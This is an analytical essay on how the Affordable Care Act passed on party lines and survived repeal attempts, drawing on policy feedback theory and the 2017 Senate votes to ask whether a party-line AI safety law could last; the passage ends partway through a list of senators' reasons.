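# What the survival of the Affordable Care Act shows about laws passed by one party, and about a possible AI safety law

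## The law, how it passed, and what it means for a law to last

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), or Obamacare, is the US federal law that President Barack Obama signed on March 23, 2010, to extend health insurance to people who lacked it. Most Americans already had insurance through an employer or through public programmes such as Medicare, for the elderly, and Medicaid, for some of the poor. Anyone else who wanted insurance had to buy their own policy, and insurers could turn them away for being ill. In the years before the law, about 14 to 16 per cent of the population had no insurance. By 2023 this had fallen to 7.7 per cent, a record low, according to *The Affordable Care Act 101*, an overview by KFF, a nonprofit that researches health policy.

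No Republican voted for the Affordable Care Act, and Republicans spent much of the following decade trying to repeal it, but it is still in force. This history is relevant to artificial intelligence because a law to make AI safer might also have to pass with only one party's votes, and the other party might then undo it at the first chance.

### What the law does

An insurer selling policies to individuals may not reject an applicant because of illness, charge a sick person more, or refuse to cover an existing condition. Premiums may vary only with age, location, family size and tobacco use, and older adults pay at most three times what younger ones pay. Plans must cover ten categories of care, including hospital stays, maternity care and prescription drugs, and may not set dollar limits on that care.

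On their own, such rules give healthy people a reason to wait until they fall ill to buy insurance. The remaining customers are then sicker on average, premiums rise, and more healthy people leave. A handful of states had tried such rules without requiring anyone to buy insurance. Premiums rose, and some of those states abandoned the reform, as the law professor Gabriel Scheffler recounts in a 2024 article in the *Washington University Law Review*. The ACA therefore included an individual mandate, which required most people to have insurance or pay a tax penalty. At full strength, the penalty was the greater of $695 a person or 2.5 per cent of household income.

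To make insurance affordable, the law also subsidises it. Every state has a marketplace, an exchange on which people without job-based or public insurance buy private plans, and a premium tax credit lowers the monthly bill there. The government takes as a benchmark the second-cheapest plan in the mid-level "silver" tier, works out how much of their income the customer should contribute, and pays the rest:

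credit = benchmark premium − (contribution rate × income)

In a KFF example with 2025 figures, the benchmark plan costs $6,000 a year and the customer earns $37,650. The contribution rate at that income is 4 per cent, so the customer owes $1,506 and the credit is $4,494. If the benchmark premium then rises by $1,000 while income and rate stay the same, the credit also rises by $1,000, and the Treasury pays the whole increase. Customers without a credit pay such increases themselves. Under the original 2010 schedule, the contribution ran from about 2 per cent of income at the federal poverty level to nearly 10 per cent at three to four times that level, and anyone earning more than four times the poverty level got no credit. A separate subsidy reduces deductibles for people on lower incomes.

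The law expanded Medicaid, which the states run largely with federal money, for the poorest people. Medicaid had mainly covered particular groups, such as low-income children, pregnant women and people with disabilities. The expansion opened it to nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 138 per cent of the poverty level (the poverty level was $15,650 for a single person in 2025). The federal government paid the full cost for the first three years and now pays 90 per cent. The Supreme Court made the expansion optional for states in 2012, and by the start of 2025 forty states and the District of Columbia had adopted it. Most of the gain in coverage has come from Medicaid, followed by the marketplaces.

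Congress meant the law to pay for itself. The law combined savings in Medicare with taxes and fees on individuals, employers, health insurers and makers of medical devices. It also included an excise tax, soon known as the "Cadillac tax", on the most expensive employer health plans.

### What began in 2010 and what waited until 2014

Little of the law took effect at once, according to the government timeline reprinted in the Institute of Medicine's *Key Features of the Affordable Care Act by Year* (2014). From September 2010, insurers could no longer refuse children with pre-existing conditions, cancel a sick customer's policy over a paperwork error, or set lifetime limits on benefits. Young adults could stay on a parent's plan until they turned 26. An estimated four million older people who had hit a gap in Medicare's drug coverage were due a one-time cheque for $250.

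The major provisions took effect later, on January 1, 2014. They were guaranteed coverage for adults, the marketplaces, the premium tax credits, the Medicaid expansion and the individual mandate.

The main benefits were delayed largely to lower the law's estimated cost. Obama had pledged that the law would cost no more than about $900 billion and would not add to the deficit. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, generally counts over ten years, so leaving the main benefits out of the first few years reduced the total. Scheffler treats this as one case of an "enactment-entrenchment tradeoff", in which the choices that help a bill pass make the resulting law easier to undo. A law is entrenched when undoing it has become politically or legally difficult, and a benefit that nobody has yet received is easy to take away.

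The House voted to repeal the whole law in January 2011. The bill died in the Senate, which Democrats still controlled, and Obama had promised to veto it anyway. The marketplaces had no customers yet, so support from customers cannot explain why the law survived that year.

### A party-line law

A party-line law is one whose final passage had no votes, or almost none, from the opposing party. The House passed its own version of the ACA in November 2009 by 220–215, with one Republican in favour and 39 Democrats against (ProPublica, *House Vote 887*). The Senate did not take up that bill and passed a different one in December by 60–39, with 58 Democrats and two independents in favour, 39 Republicans against and one Republican not voting (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 396*).

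Senators can hold up most bills by prolonging debate, a tactic known as the filibuster, and stopping them takes three-fifths of the chamber, or sixty votes. The Democrats had exactly sixty until January 2010, when they lost a Massachusetts seat in a special election. House Democrats who disliked parts of the Senate's bill could no longer expect the Senate to pass a revised version in the ordinary way, so they had to accept the Senate's text and amend it through a second bill.

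For the second bill they used reconciliation, a budget procedure that limits Senate debate to 20 hours, so a simple majority is enough to pass a bill. But the Byrd rule restricts what the bill can contain. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), any senator can challenge a provision that does not change federal spending or revenue, or that changes either only incidentally to some other purpose.

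The House passed the Senate's bill on March 21, 2010, by 219–212. All 178 Republicans voted no, along with 34 Democrats, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 165*. A bill amending it followed within days. Senate Republicans used the budget rules to strike two provisions on student loans, Edward Epstein of *Congressional Quarterly* reported, and the Senate then passed the rest by 56–43. The last House vote was 220–207, again without any Republican votes in favour, according to ProPublica's *House Vote 194*.

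More than one in eight House Democrats voted against the main bill, and it would have failed if four more had done so. "Without opposition votes" therefore means only that no Republicans voted for it.

Reconciliation also shaped what opponents could later do. A bare majority can use it to change taxes and subsidies, and a later bare majority can use it to change them back. Rules on whom an insurer must accept are harder to change this way because they are not budget items. An AI safety law would presumably mostly impose duties on companies and involve little money. If so, one party could probably not pass it through reconciliation and would need sixty senators or a change to the filibuster. The sixty-vote requirement would then also protect the law from an opposing majority with fewer than sixty senators.

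### Three meanings of survival

Whether the ACA survived depends on what one counts.

Formal survival means that the statute remains on the books. The ACA has survived in this sense through more than 2,000 legal challenges and over 70 attempts at repeal in Congress by Scheffler's count. The marketplaces opened on schedule for 2027 sign-ups on November 1, 2026, though average prices were about 13 per cent higher (Hussein, 2026, *What to know about the Affordable Care Act's open enrollment period*). But a law can survive formally while some of its provisions lose their practical force. The individual mandate is still in the statute, for example, but the penalty for ignoring it has been zero dollars since 2019.

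Functional survival means the law still does most of what Congress passed it to do, measured by money, coverage or enforcement. A good measure for the marketplaces is effectuated enrolment, the number of people who signed up for a plan and paid for it. This number fell from 22.1 million in 2025 to 19.2 million in February 2026, after the larger tax credits introduced in 2021 expired, according to KFF's *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026). Sign-ups fell by only about one million, but many people who had picked a plan or been re-enrolled automatically then cancelled or did not pay. Paid enrolment in early 2026 was still more than two and a half times its 2014 level.

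The law still works for coverage, but its record on its other aims is much poorer. Congress has repealed the Cadillac tax, the taxes on insurers and device makers, the Independent Payment Advisory Board, which was meant to restrain Medicare spending, and a public long-term care insurance programme that had never opened. Scheffler cites an estimate that the three tax repeals together cost the government around $375 billion over ten years. Someone who thought the point of the ACA was to control costs could reasonably say that it did not survive.

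A law can also grow, when Congress or the states add to it after it has passed. In 2021 Congress raised the premium tax credits and, for the first time, gave them to people earning more than four times the poverty level. These enhanced credits were temporary, and when they lapsed at the end of 2025, the schedule went back to roughly what Congress had written in 2010. The law lost an addition but kept its original design. It has shrunk since 2025, though it is still larger than it was in 2014.

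Political scientists who study reforms after enactment have the same difficulty defining "last". In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik asked why some admired reforms endure while politicians quietly reverse or erode others. *Conceptualising reform endurance* (2023) treats endurance as a mixture of stability and change. A law that never adapted might not last long.

### From the health law to an AI safety law

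The argument that connects the ACA to AI has five parts:

1. The ACA was a party-line law.
2. It lasted.
3. It lasted because it created constituencies, meaning people and organisations that gain from a law and act to keep it.
4. An AI safety law could create constituencies of a similar kind.
5. So passing such a law with one party's votes need not doom it.

The roll calls show that the ACA was a party-line law. Court rulings, budgets and enrolment data are the evidence on whether it lasted. So far the statute has lasted, its coverage largely has, and its cost controls mostly have not.

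It is much harder to show that constituencies explain the law's survival. About 45 million people now get coverage through the law, and Dionne and Keeney (2025), of the Brookings Institution, argue in *Obamacare's popularity is the Republicans' problem* that benefits voters have come to appreciate are "almost impossible to repeal or shrink". The enhanced credits expired two weeks after they published the piece on December 18, 2025, although 74 per cent of adults in a KFF poll they cite wanted Congress to extend the credits. Their claim has held up on repeal, but it looks too strong on shrinking benefits.

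Scheffler is also more sceptical of the constituency explanation for why repeal failed. The law might have fallen in 2012 if Chief Justice John Roberts had not changed his mind, as he reportedly did, or in 2017 if Senator John McCain had voted the other way. Many things could have decided results that close, so defenders of the constituency explanation need evidence beyond the law's survival.

Theories of policy feedback, which describe how an existing law affects later politics, predict who should have come to support the ACA and when. Lobbying records show whether hospitals, insurers and state governments did, and roll-call votes on repeal show which lawmakers broke with their party. Surveys can track whether people who gained coverage changed their views. Because states adopted the Medicaid expansion unevenly, researchers can also use it as a natural experiment, comparing voters in similar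 places with and without it.

The parts of the law that Congress removed also fit the constituency explanation rather well. Almost every part that it repealed or made ineffective was a burden on somebody, such as a tax, a penalty or a limit on spending. The long-term care programme is an exception, but it had never paid anyone a benefit. The tax credits and the Medicaid expansion, which pay for people's care, remain. Scheffler observes that the industry taxes and the Medicare board had powerful opponents and no organised supporters, and survived only while they were tied to the popular parts of the law or Obama could veto their repeal.

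This is less encouraging for an AI safety law. A law requiring frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to test those models and report dangers would impose costs on a few firms, which would have strong reasons to lobby against it. Its main benefit, a lower chance of disaster, would be spread thinly over everyone. In that respect it resembles the medical device tax more than Medicaid. The evidence on whether anyone would defend it anyway is indirect. It comes from the fate of other laws that regulate an industry without paying benefits, the party votes and polls on AI rules so far, and the interests of the groups that might gain from such a law.

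The conclusion is modest, and part of it does not depend on the constituency explanation. Even if the ACA survived by luck, its survival refutes the idea that party-line laws always fall. Estimating how often they fall requires a comparison with other laws, including those that failed. But if the ACA survived mainly because of luck, vetoes and Senate procedure, it gives no particular reason to expect that people would defend an AI safety law.

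## What theories of policy feedback predict

In policy feedback, a law changes people's interests, habits and opinions, and these changes then affect what happens to the law. Political scientists long treated laws mainly as the result of competition among voters, parties and lobbies. But in a 1935 book on the American tariff, E. E. Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". This effect was later named policy feedback.

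Pierson (1993), in *When Effect Becomes Cause*, sorted a growing number of examples into two ways that policies shape later politics. A policy can give people resources, and so something to lose. It can also change how they interpret politics, including whom they credit or blame for what happens to them. Pierson did not claim to know how common either effect was, because most of the evidence came from single cases. Campbell (2020), in *The Affordable Care Act and Mass Policy Feedbacks*, describes another problem with that evidence: researchers often started with a programme that had survived and looked back for features that might explain why. The ACA allowed a fairer test because scholars could record their predictions before the main benefits began in 2014.

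### Something to lose

The resource route starts with a payment or some other advantage that recipients come to rely on. A family budgets around a subsidy, or a hospital hires staff because more of its patients can now pay. Cutting the payment would then cause them definite harm, which gives them a reason to organise, and politicians who propose the cut can guess who will be angry. Most of the taxpayers who fund the benefit lose too little to organise against it.

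Lobbies often appear after the policy they defend. Pierson cites Civil War veterans, who organised in earnest once Congress had begun to make their pensions more generous, and then demanded more. A policy can also help a lobby recruit. AARP, the main American organisation for older people, sold its members health insurance before Medicare existed, and afterwards sold them policies to fill the gaps in Medicare. This gave older people a private reason to join, and AARP gained members it could mobilise.

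Loss aversion strengthens the effect. People tend to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain of the same size, so taking away a subsidy should cause more anger than never granting it. Scheffler lists this among the standard reasons for believing that social programmes are hard to dismantle.

Scheffler also gives a good counterexample. In March 2021 Congress enlarged the Child Tax Credit, a benefit for families with children, for one year only. Its supporters counted on it becoming too popular to drop. Researchers credited it with lifting 3.7 million children out of poverty, but Congress let it lapse that December. One plausible reason is that nobody had to vote to take the money away. If so, loss aversion protects a permanent benefit much better than one with an end date.

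The resources and incentives a law creates can also work against it, by producing organised opposition that did not exist when Congress passed it. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel's study of how American business responded to the regulatory laws of the early 1970s. Because those laws applied to many industries at once, executives who had seen themselves as steelmakers or retailers discovered a common interest. They formed or revived groups such as the Business Roundtable and the US Chamber of Commerce to pursue it.

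### Knowing whom to credit

The interpretive route works only if people notice the benefit (visibility) and connect it to something the government did (traceability). They may then conclude that the programme is worth keeping and that it is meant for people like them.

Medicare is the model case. Congress passed it in 1965 and it was running within a year. It serves an easily defined group, mainly the elderly, who carry a card marked "Medicare". Workers pay for it partly through a payroll tax, so retired people tend to feel they have earned it. Franklin Roosevelt had defended the same kind of tax for Social Security, the federal pension, arguing that "no damn politician" could ever scrap the programme once people had paid in.

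Lyndon Johnson trusted this logic enough to use it on the doctors, who had fought Medicare. Patashnik and Zelizer write in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that Johnson invited the leaders of the American Medical Association to the White House for what they expected to be a press conference about Vietnam. When a reporter asked whether they would boycott Medicare, Johnson told their most senior representative to answer, and the doctor promised to obey the law.

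Medicare is a less clear example, however, because it already had much of the acceptance that feedback is supposed to produce when it passed. A narrow majority of House Republicans and almost half of Republican senators voted for it.

The ACA lacks most of Medicare's advantages. Marketplace customers get their insurance card from a private insurer, and people in the Medicaid expansion deal with a state programme. Many of the law's rules improve private policies, and customers can easily credit the insurer for the improvement. The political scientist Suzanne Mettler calls such benefits the "submerged state". Scheffler cites a poll from the 2017 repeal debate in which only 61 per cent of adults knew that many people would lose coverage if Congress repealed the law.

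Campbell adds that recipients of Social Security and Medicare can recognise one another, and some live in the same communities. A 24-year-old on a parent's plan, a cleaner on Medicaid and a self-employed designer with a tax credit have no particular reason to think of themselves as a group, and an organisation trying to recruit them would struggle to find them. Their benefit is also harder to notice than a pension, because insurance helps only if a person falls ill, and helps less if the deductible is high.

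Making a law more visible does not always build support for it. People in states that refused the Medicaid expansion could see that a well-known federal law had done little for them. Some may have blamed the people who wrote the law for their own state's decision.

### When feedback is weak or turns against the law

Patashnik and Zelizer doubted that the ACA was secure when they published their article in December 2013, just before its main benefits began. They identified three choices at the time of passage that weaken later support.

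One is to make the benefits too small or deliver them too late. Model Cities, an urban renewal programme of the 1960s, was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities. To win votes, its sponsors spread eligibility across 227 congressional districts without raising the total budget. No city then received enough money to fight for the programme, and it was merged into another funding stream within a few years.

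Another is to leave the law's opponents with their organisations and powers intact. The ACA did this almost by design, since it built on the existing insurance industry and gave much of the work to state governments, some of them hostile.

The last is to pass the law narrowly. Political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that the more members vote against a bill, the more likely a later Congress is to amend it. Patashnik and Zelizer suspect that opposition from a whole party is worse than the same number of scattered votes, though they say systematic data are lacking. A party has the staff, money and motive to keep fighting a law after individual opponents would have moved on. Close votes may also make companies doubt that a law will last and put off the investments that would have given them a reason to defend it.

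None of this has to be permanent. Social Security was also fragile at first. Workers began paying the tax in 1937, but regular pensions were not due to start until 1942. In 1939 a Democratic Congress changed the start date to 1940 and raised the benefits, and in 1950 another Democratic Congress expanded the programme again. Dwight Eisenhower, a Republican president, then accepted it. Congress strengthened the ACA in a similar way in 2021 by increasing its premium tax credits, but only temporarily.

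Patashnik and Zelizer judged that consolidating the ACA would take several years and most likely require a Democratic win in the 2016 presidential election. The Democrats lost that election, but the law survived. Either it was consolidated faster than Patashnik and Zelizer expected, or it survived for some other reason.

Oberlander and Weaver (2015), in *Unraveling from Within?*, go further and argue that a policy can generate its own opposition, which they call self-undermining feedback. They distinguish three forms:

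- Political: people notice a concentrated loss, blame the law and organise against it.
- Fiscal: the programme's costs outgrow its funding, and the officials who guard the budget turn on it.
- Administrative: a conspicuous failure damages the reputation and morale of the agency in charge.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 shows how quickly this can happen. It extended Medicare's benefits and charged the elderly for the extension, with the richest paying up to $800 extra. It passed by a wide margin with Ronald Reagan's support, but the costs arrived before most of the benefits. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum, and even poorer pensioners who stood to gain turned against the law. Congress repealed it by large margins about a year later, even though members of both parties had voted for it.

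The ACA produced both kinds of feedback at once. In autumn 2013 the federal enrolment website failed at its launch, and insurers cancelled policies that did not meet the new standards, although Obama had promised that people who liked their plan could keep it. Meanwhile, millions of people were about to gain coverage. Oberlander and Weaver think the balance between such effects is what matters, and that party conflict shifted it against the law by amplifying the losses and obscuring the gains.

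They also made predictions that we can now check. They noted that the medical device tax raised little money and that Congress could remove it without endangering the main benefits, which made repeal more likely. They expected the "Cadillac tax" to undermine itself more than the rest of the law. Congress repealed both taxes in 2019. They predicted that the law would become harder to dislodge as more patients and hospitals came to depend on it, even if a Republican won in 2016. This forecast proved more accurate than the one from 2013. They themselves attributed the law's survival through its first five years to the president's veto and the Senate's sixty-vote rule.

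*Policy Feedback and the Politics of the Affordable Care Act* (Béland, Rocco and Waddan, 2019) concludes that the feedback from each part of the ACA should be judged separately. The ban on refusing sick customers was popular, applied nationwide and took hold quickly. The Medicaid expansion met fierce resistance in some states, but won the support of governors and hospitals where it went ahead. The individual mandate gained almost no supporters. The parts also affected one another. Republicans wanted to end the mandate and keep the protection for sick people, but budget forecasters predicted that this would leave many more people uninsured. The marketplaces have continued to operate without a penalty for going uninsured, so the protection depended on the mandate less than many economists had feared.

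### Why a popular programme need not help its party

Many Democrats hoped that people who gained insurance would start voting for Democrats and protect the law at elections. In *The Democrats’ Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, Galvin and Thurston (2017) break this hope into three steps and doubt each one.

Voters must first connect the benefit to the party responsible. Many do not know that they receive a benefit, let alone who voted for it. The stimulus law of 2009 paid for improvements to 22,000 miles of road in its first year but only 230 miles of new road. A year after it passed, almost two-thirds of people in a Pew survey did not believe it had created jobs.

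They must then become attached to that party. Party loyalty usually forms early in life and changes slowly, and it shapes what people think of a policy more often than the reverse. Finally, they must vote for the party reliably, which even sympathetic people often fail to do. During Obama's presidency, the Democrats lost 63 House seats, 11 Senate seats and almost 1,000 seats in state legislatures.

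Galvin and Thurston see a tradeoff between broad support and partisan advantage. The policies with the broadest support, such as Social Security, tend to have supporters in both parties, so they give neither party much advantage. A policy that voters firmly associate with one party is more exposed when the other takes power. Having supporters in both parties may therefore help a law survive. A Republican senator has more reason to worry about a Medicaid recipient who votes Republican and wants to keep the program than about a loyal Democrat, whose vote the senator was unlikely to win anyway.

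### What sponsors give up to pass a law

Congress did not design the ACA to deliver the fast, generous and visible benefits that may protect a law. Scheffler explains this by an enactment-entrenchment tradeoff, in which the choices that get a bill passed can leave the law vulnerable.

The ACA's sponsors faced a spending limit, powerful industries, and a public that mostly had insurance and feared losing it. To stay under Obama's limit, they delayed the law's main benefits until 2014, cut the proposed subsidies and made the marketplace plans less generous. The delay gave opponents almost four years to attack a law that had done little for most people. Some customers faced large bills despite having insurance, and resented the law that had brought them into the market. The sponsors saved a little more by having states pay a small share of the Medicaid expansion, which Scheffler thinks helped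 the states that challenged the expansion in court.

Budget rules also shaped the long-term care programme. It would have collected premiums for years before paying out much, so it appeared to reduce the deficit by about $70 billion in its first decade, just over half of the savings claimed for the entire law. Official forecasters warned that it would add to deficits later. In 2011, the Obama administration abandoned it as unsustainable.

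The sponsors built on the existing system to avoid frightening people who were already insured. This made the law complicated and its benefits hard to see. The sponsors also bargained with some of the industries and taxed others. Such a bargain binds only the Congress that makes it, so the industries could still lobby for changes later.

It is debatable how much of this was unavoidable. Eileen Burgin, who interviewed congressional staff, found that they had paid little attention to how the law might build or lose support later. Some of the damage, including the failed website and a drafting error that led to a Supreme Court case, did nothing to win votes for the law. Scheffler's case is stronger on money, because faster and larger subsidies would have broken the spending limit, and the House majority was only a few votes. Oberlander and Weaver suspect that some Democrats would have voted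 no if they had foreseen how the law would hurt them, and it would then have failed.

### Laws that pay nobody directly

The benefits discussed so far have mostly been money or insurance. Many regulations provide neither, and a scheme by the political scientist James Q. Wilson is more useful for these. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by whether a policy's costs and benefits each fall on a small group or are spread thinly over many people.

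| | Benefits concentrated | Benefits diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs concentrated** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight, as unions and employers do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: an organised industry resists, as carmakers did over safety and pollution rules |
| **Costs diffuse** | Client politics: a small group gains and few others notice, as with rules that shielded airlines from competition | Majoritarian politics: most people pay and most expect to gain, as with Social Security |

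The labels describe tendencies, and a large law can involve several kinds of politics. The ACA's coverage spending has some features of client politics for hospitals. The law's medical device tax fits entrepreneurial politics, and safety duties on AI developers most likely would too.

Wilson was mainly explaining how policies pass. An entrepreneurial law needs a politician or campaigner who can turn a scandal or disaster into public pressure. The worry is that this pressure will fade once the law passes. Patashnik uses the term "general-interest reforms" for laws that take privileges from an organised group to benefit the public. The public tends to lose interest in these reforms just as the losing group prepares to fight the law again. Dodd-Frank, the 2010 law on banks, raised the same worry.

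Yet some general-interest reforms last. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also set an end date for the Civil Aeronautics Board, the agency that had protected them from competition. Airlines that could not adapt merged or failed. The survivors had rebuilt their businesses around the new rules, and no agency remained to restore the old ones, so the reform lasted without passengers having to organise to defend it.

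The Tax Reform Act of 1986, which also had wide support, closed loopholes in exchange for lower rates. It did not change the rules for passing tax bills, so lobbyists could return to the same committees, and Congress gradually filled the tax code with exceptions again. George H. W. Bush, who had been vice president when the reform passed, pushed for some of these exceptions as president.

Patashnik and Zelizer conclude from such cases that a law with diffuse benefits can last if it shifts power away from its opponents or if some firm or profession comes to depend on it for income. Public approval alone does much less to protect such a law.

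### Five predictions

These theories overlap, but they differ enough in what they expect that evidence can count against them.

1. If resources matter most, hospitals, insurers and state governments that receive money from the law should defend it more strongly than similar ones that do not, including where Republicans are in charge. A party-line law should fail when its opponents win power before the money flows.

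2. If interpretation matters, support should rise among people who can see a benefit and trace it to the law. A credible threat of repeal should add to this by making the benefit harder to ignore, a possibility that Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu examined by interviewing the same people repeatedly. A party-line law should fail when recipients do not realise what they would lose.

3. If self-undermining feedback is strong, Congress should remove visible burdens before it removes payments. A party-line law should fail as a whole when many people feel the burdens before the benefits arrive, or when opponents cannot remove the burdens separately.

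4. If Galvin and Thurston are right, recipients should come to support the programme without changing how they vote. The party that passed the law should then expect to lose power at some point, and the law should fail if the new majority's own voters and officials have no stake in it.

5. A regulation with diffuse benefits should last where companies have made costly changes to comply, or where somebody earns a living from enforcing it. A party-line regulation with neither should fail slowly, through exemptions, small budgets and missed deadlines, and its opponents may never need to repeal it.

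## The repeal votes of 2017

By January 2017, Republicans held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and could abolish much of the ACA without a single Democratic vote. But the law's main benefits had been in place for three years, long enough for patients, hospitals and states to come to depend on them. Mayhew and Yan (2025), in *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, count the campaign against the ACA as one of only three major drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure that Congress had approved. The other two targeted Prohibition and a clause of the Taft–Hartley labour law.

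### The bill Obama vetoed

Republicans had already used reconciliation late in 2015 to pass a bill that removed the parts of the ACA affecting the federal budget, including the premium tax credits and the Medicaid expansion, according to Ballotpedia's *Republican effort to repeal the ACA, July 2017*. The bill kept the rules on whom insurers must accept, and some conservatives complained that this was not full repeal. It also cut off a year of federal money to Planned Parenthood, a network of clinics that provides contraception, cancer screening and abortions.

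The Senate passed the bill in December 2015 with 52 votes, all of them Republican. The House approved the final text on January 6, 2016, and Obama vetoed it two days later. The House then voted 241–186 to override the veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed.

Senators had voted for this bill knowing it would not become law. In July 2017 they voted on almost the same text, this time with a president who wanted to sign it.

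### From the House bill to Graham–Cassidy

House leaders published their replacement, the American Health Care Act, on March 6, 2017. It would have ended the penalty for going without insurance, replaced the ACA's tax credits with different ones and cut Medicaid. The federal government normally pays a share of whatever a state spends on Medicaid. The House bill would have limited the payment per person and generally let the limit grow only in line with medical prices. The main Senate replacement and the later Graham–Cassidy bill would also have limited federal payments per person, according to *Predicting the Impact of Transforming the Medicaid Program on Health Centers’ Revenues*.

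Two groups of House Republicans objected. Members of the conservative Freedom Caucus thought the bill kept too much of the ACA, while moderates worried about people losing coverage. The leaders cancelled the vote on March 24, minutes before it was due to start.

Most reporters blamed the Freedom Caucus for the cancelled vote. Garlick (2018) argues in *Mercy and Malice* that the moderates mattered more, because the caucus would happily have voted no in public, while moderates wanted neither to support the bill nor to defy the White House. Cancelling the vote spared them the choice. Garlick was working for a Democratic congressman at the time and was inferring motives from a vote that never happened. The argument is still plausible, and the reporters' evidence was also limited, since they could quote only members who were willing to talk.

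The White House then encouraged a deal between the Freedom Caucus and Tom MacArthur, who chaired a group of moderates. MacArthur conceded so much that the group removed him as its chairman. The House passed the amended bill on May 4 by 217–213.

Republicans held 52 Senate seats, so they could lose two votes and still win, because Vice President Mike Pence could break a tie. Majority leader Mitch McConnell bypassed the usual committees and had a small working group draft the bill. On July 25 the Senate split 50–50 on whether to begin debate, and Pence broke the tie in favor. Susan Collins of Maine and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska were the only Republicans to vote no. Three versions of repeal then failed in four days.

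| Date in 2017 | Bill | Estimated rise in the number of uninsured people over ten years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 24 | House replacement, first version | 24 million | No vote |
| May 4 | House replacement, amended | 23 million (published May 24) | Passed the House, 217–213 |
| July 25 | Senate replacement | 22 million (July 20 draft) | Failed, 43–57 |
| July 26 | Repeal with a two-year delay | 32 million | Failed, 45–55 |
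| July 28 | "Skinny" repeal | 16 million | Failed, 49–51 |
| September 26 | Graham–Cassidy | No official figure | No vote |

The "skinny" bill would have ended the mandates on individuals and employers, repealed the medical device tax and cut off federal funding to Planned Parenthood for a year. It left the Medicaid expansion and the tax credits in place. Republican leaders told senators that it would never become law. They meant it to start a conference in which negotiators from both chambers would write a fuller bill.

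Several senators did not trust this plan. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina said that enacting the bill as it stood would be "the dumbest thing in history" politically. Graham, Ron Johnson, Bill Cassidy and John McCain demanded that House Speaker Paul Ryan promise the House would not simply pass it. Ryan persuaded Graham and Johnson in a phone call, but not McCain, according to KFF Health News' *McCain Votes No, Derails ‘Skinny Repeal’ In Marathon Session* (2017). McCain, who had interrupted treatment for brain cancer to return for the debate, joined Collins and Murkowski in voting no early on July 28.

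Graham and Cassidy tried again in September. Their bill would have given the states control of much of the ACA's money and moved some of it from states that had expanded Medicaid to states that had not. The Senate's permission to use reconciliation ran out on September 30. McCain opposed the bill, and so did Rand Paul of Kentucky, who complained that it did not repeal Obamacare. Collins announced her opposition on September 25, and McConnell dropped the bill the next day.

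### What the budget office counted

The Congressional Budget Office estimated how many more people would be uninsured under each bill than under existing law. For the first House bill, it expected 14 million more in 2018, 21 million in 2020 and 24 million in 2026.

The estimates counted several kinds of people, though politicians usually described all of them as losing their insurance. Most of the projected increase in the uninsured in 2018 came from ending the mandate penalty. Some people would stop buying insurance once they no longer faced a fine, and others would drop it because premiums had risen. The later increases came largely from cuts to Medicaid and smaller subsidies. The 16 million that Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) reports for the "skinny" bill presumably came mostly from ending the mandate. That estimate was probably too high, since the marketplaces remained fairly stable after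 Congress removed the penalty.

The figure for repeal with delay is harder to discount, because that bill would have ended the payments themselves. CBO's *H.R. 1628, Obamacare Repeal Reconciliation Act of 2017* (2017) projected that it would leave 17 million more people uninsured in 2018 and lower the federal deficit by $473 billion over the decade. The Senate replacement would have cut federal Medicaid spending by $756 billion over ten years, according to CBO figures in *New CBO Estimate*, a paper by CBPP, a think tank that opposed the bill.

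With these numbers, voters could easily understand the health policy debate in terms of lost coverage. Garlick writes that opposition among House moderates "quietly crystallized" when the 24 million figure appeared. Political scientists writing for Good Authority argue that the expected losses were too large for leaders to protect members from blame by how they arranged the vote. In *Sen. Collins' Statement on Health Care Vote* (2017), Collins discussed the bills in turn and gave coverage estimates for each of the first three.

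The House passed its amended bill on May 4 without waiting for a new estimate from the Congressional Budget Office. When the office published one almost three weeks later, its projection of how many more people would be uninsured was only a million lower than the March estimate that had alarmed moderates. The estimates seem to have influenced a few senators who were already uneasy, which was enough to defeat repeal because Republicans held only 52 Senate seats.

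Senate leaders also moved faster than the budget office. The office had not yet estimated the final version of the Senate replacement, so the bill was open to an objection that took sixty votes to overcome, as the accounting firm EY explains in *Senate defeats revised BCRA amendment, debate continues* (2017). The text of the "skinny" bill appeared at about 10 p.m., the office's estimate began circulating around midnight, and the vote closed at about 1:45 a.m.

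The Congressional Budget Office can estimate how many people would lose health insurance if the Affordable Care Act were repealed. Defenders of an AI safety law would probably have no such number, because there is no agreed way to estimate how many people its repeal would expose to an AI accident.

### Six senators who changed their votes

The vote on repeal with delay is the best evidence that the prospect of real consequences changed votes. Six of the seven Republicans who voted against the bill had voted for a nearly identical one in 2015 (Mukherjee 2017, *6 of the 7 Republicans Who Sunk the Latest GOP Health Care Bill*). Collins, the seventh, voted no both times.

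Of the 52 senators who passed the 2015 repeal bill, 48 were still in office, according to Reason's *Six Republicans Who Voted for Obamacare Repeal in 2015*. Forty-two of them voted for repeal again, and so did all three Republicans who had joined the Senate since. The bill would have passed 51–49 if the other six had repeated their earlier votes, as Rand Paul had urged them to do.

The six gave different reasons:

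- **Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia** named the people who had gained from her state's Medicaid expansion, and the opioid crisis. "I did not come to Washington to hurt people," she said in *Capito Statement on Health Care Vote to Repeal Obamacare*.
- **Rob Portman of Ohio** said he would have considered voting yes if the bill had left Medicaid intact and let the two chambers negotiate a replacement. He also feared that more insurers would leave Ohio, where 19 counties were about to have none on the marketplace, according to WOSU's *Portman Adds To Defeat Of Obamacare Repeal Without Replacement* (2017). Ohio's Republican governor, John Kasich, had urged him not to accept extra opioid money in exchange for Medicaid cuts.
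- **Dean Heller of Nevada** said that repeal without an immediate replacement would create more uncertainty in his state's "already fragile market", Word & Brown's *Senate Republicans Fail in Full Repeal Bid* reported.
- **Lamar Alexander of Tennessee** still wanted to repeal and replace the law, but did not think the people of his state would accept repeal on its own.
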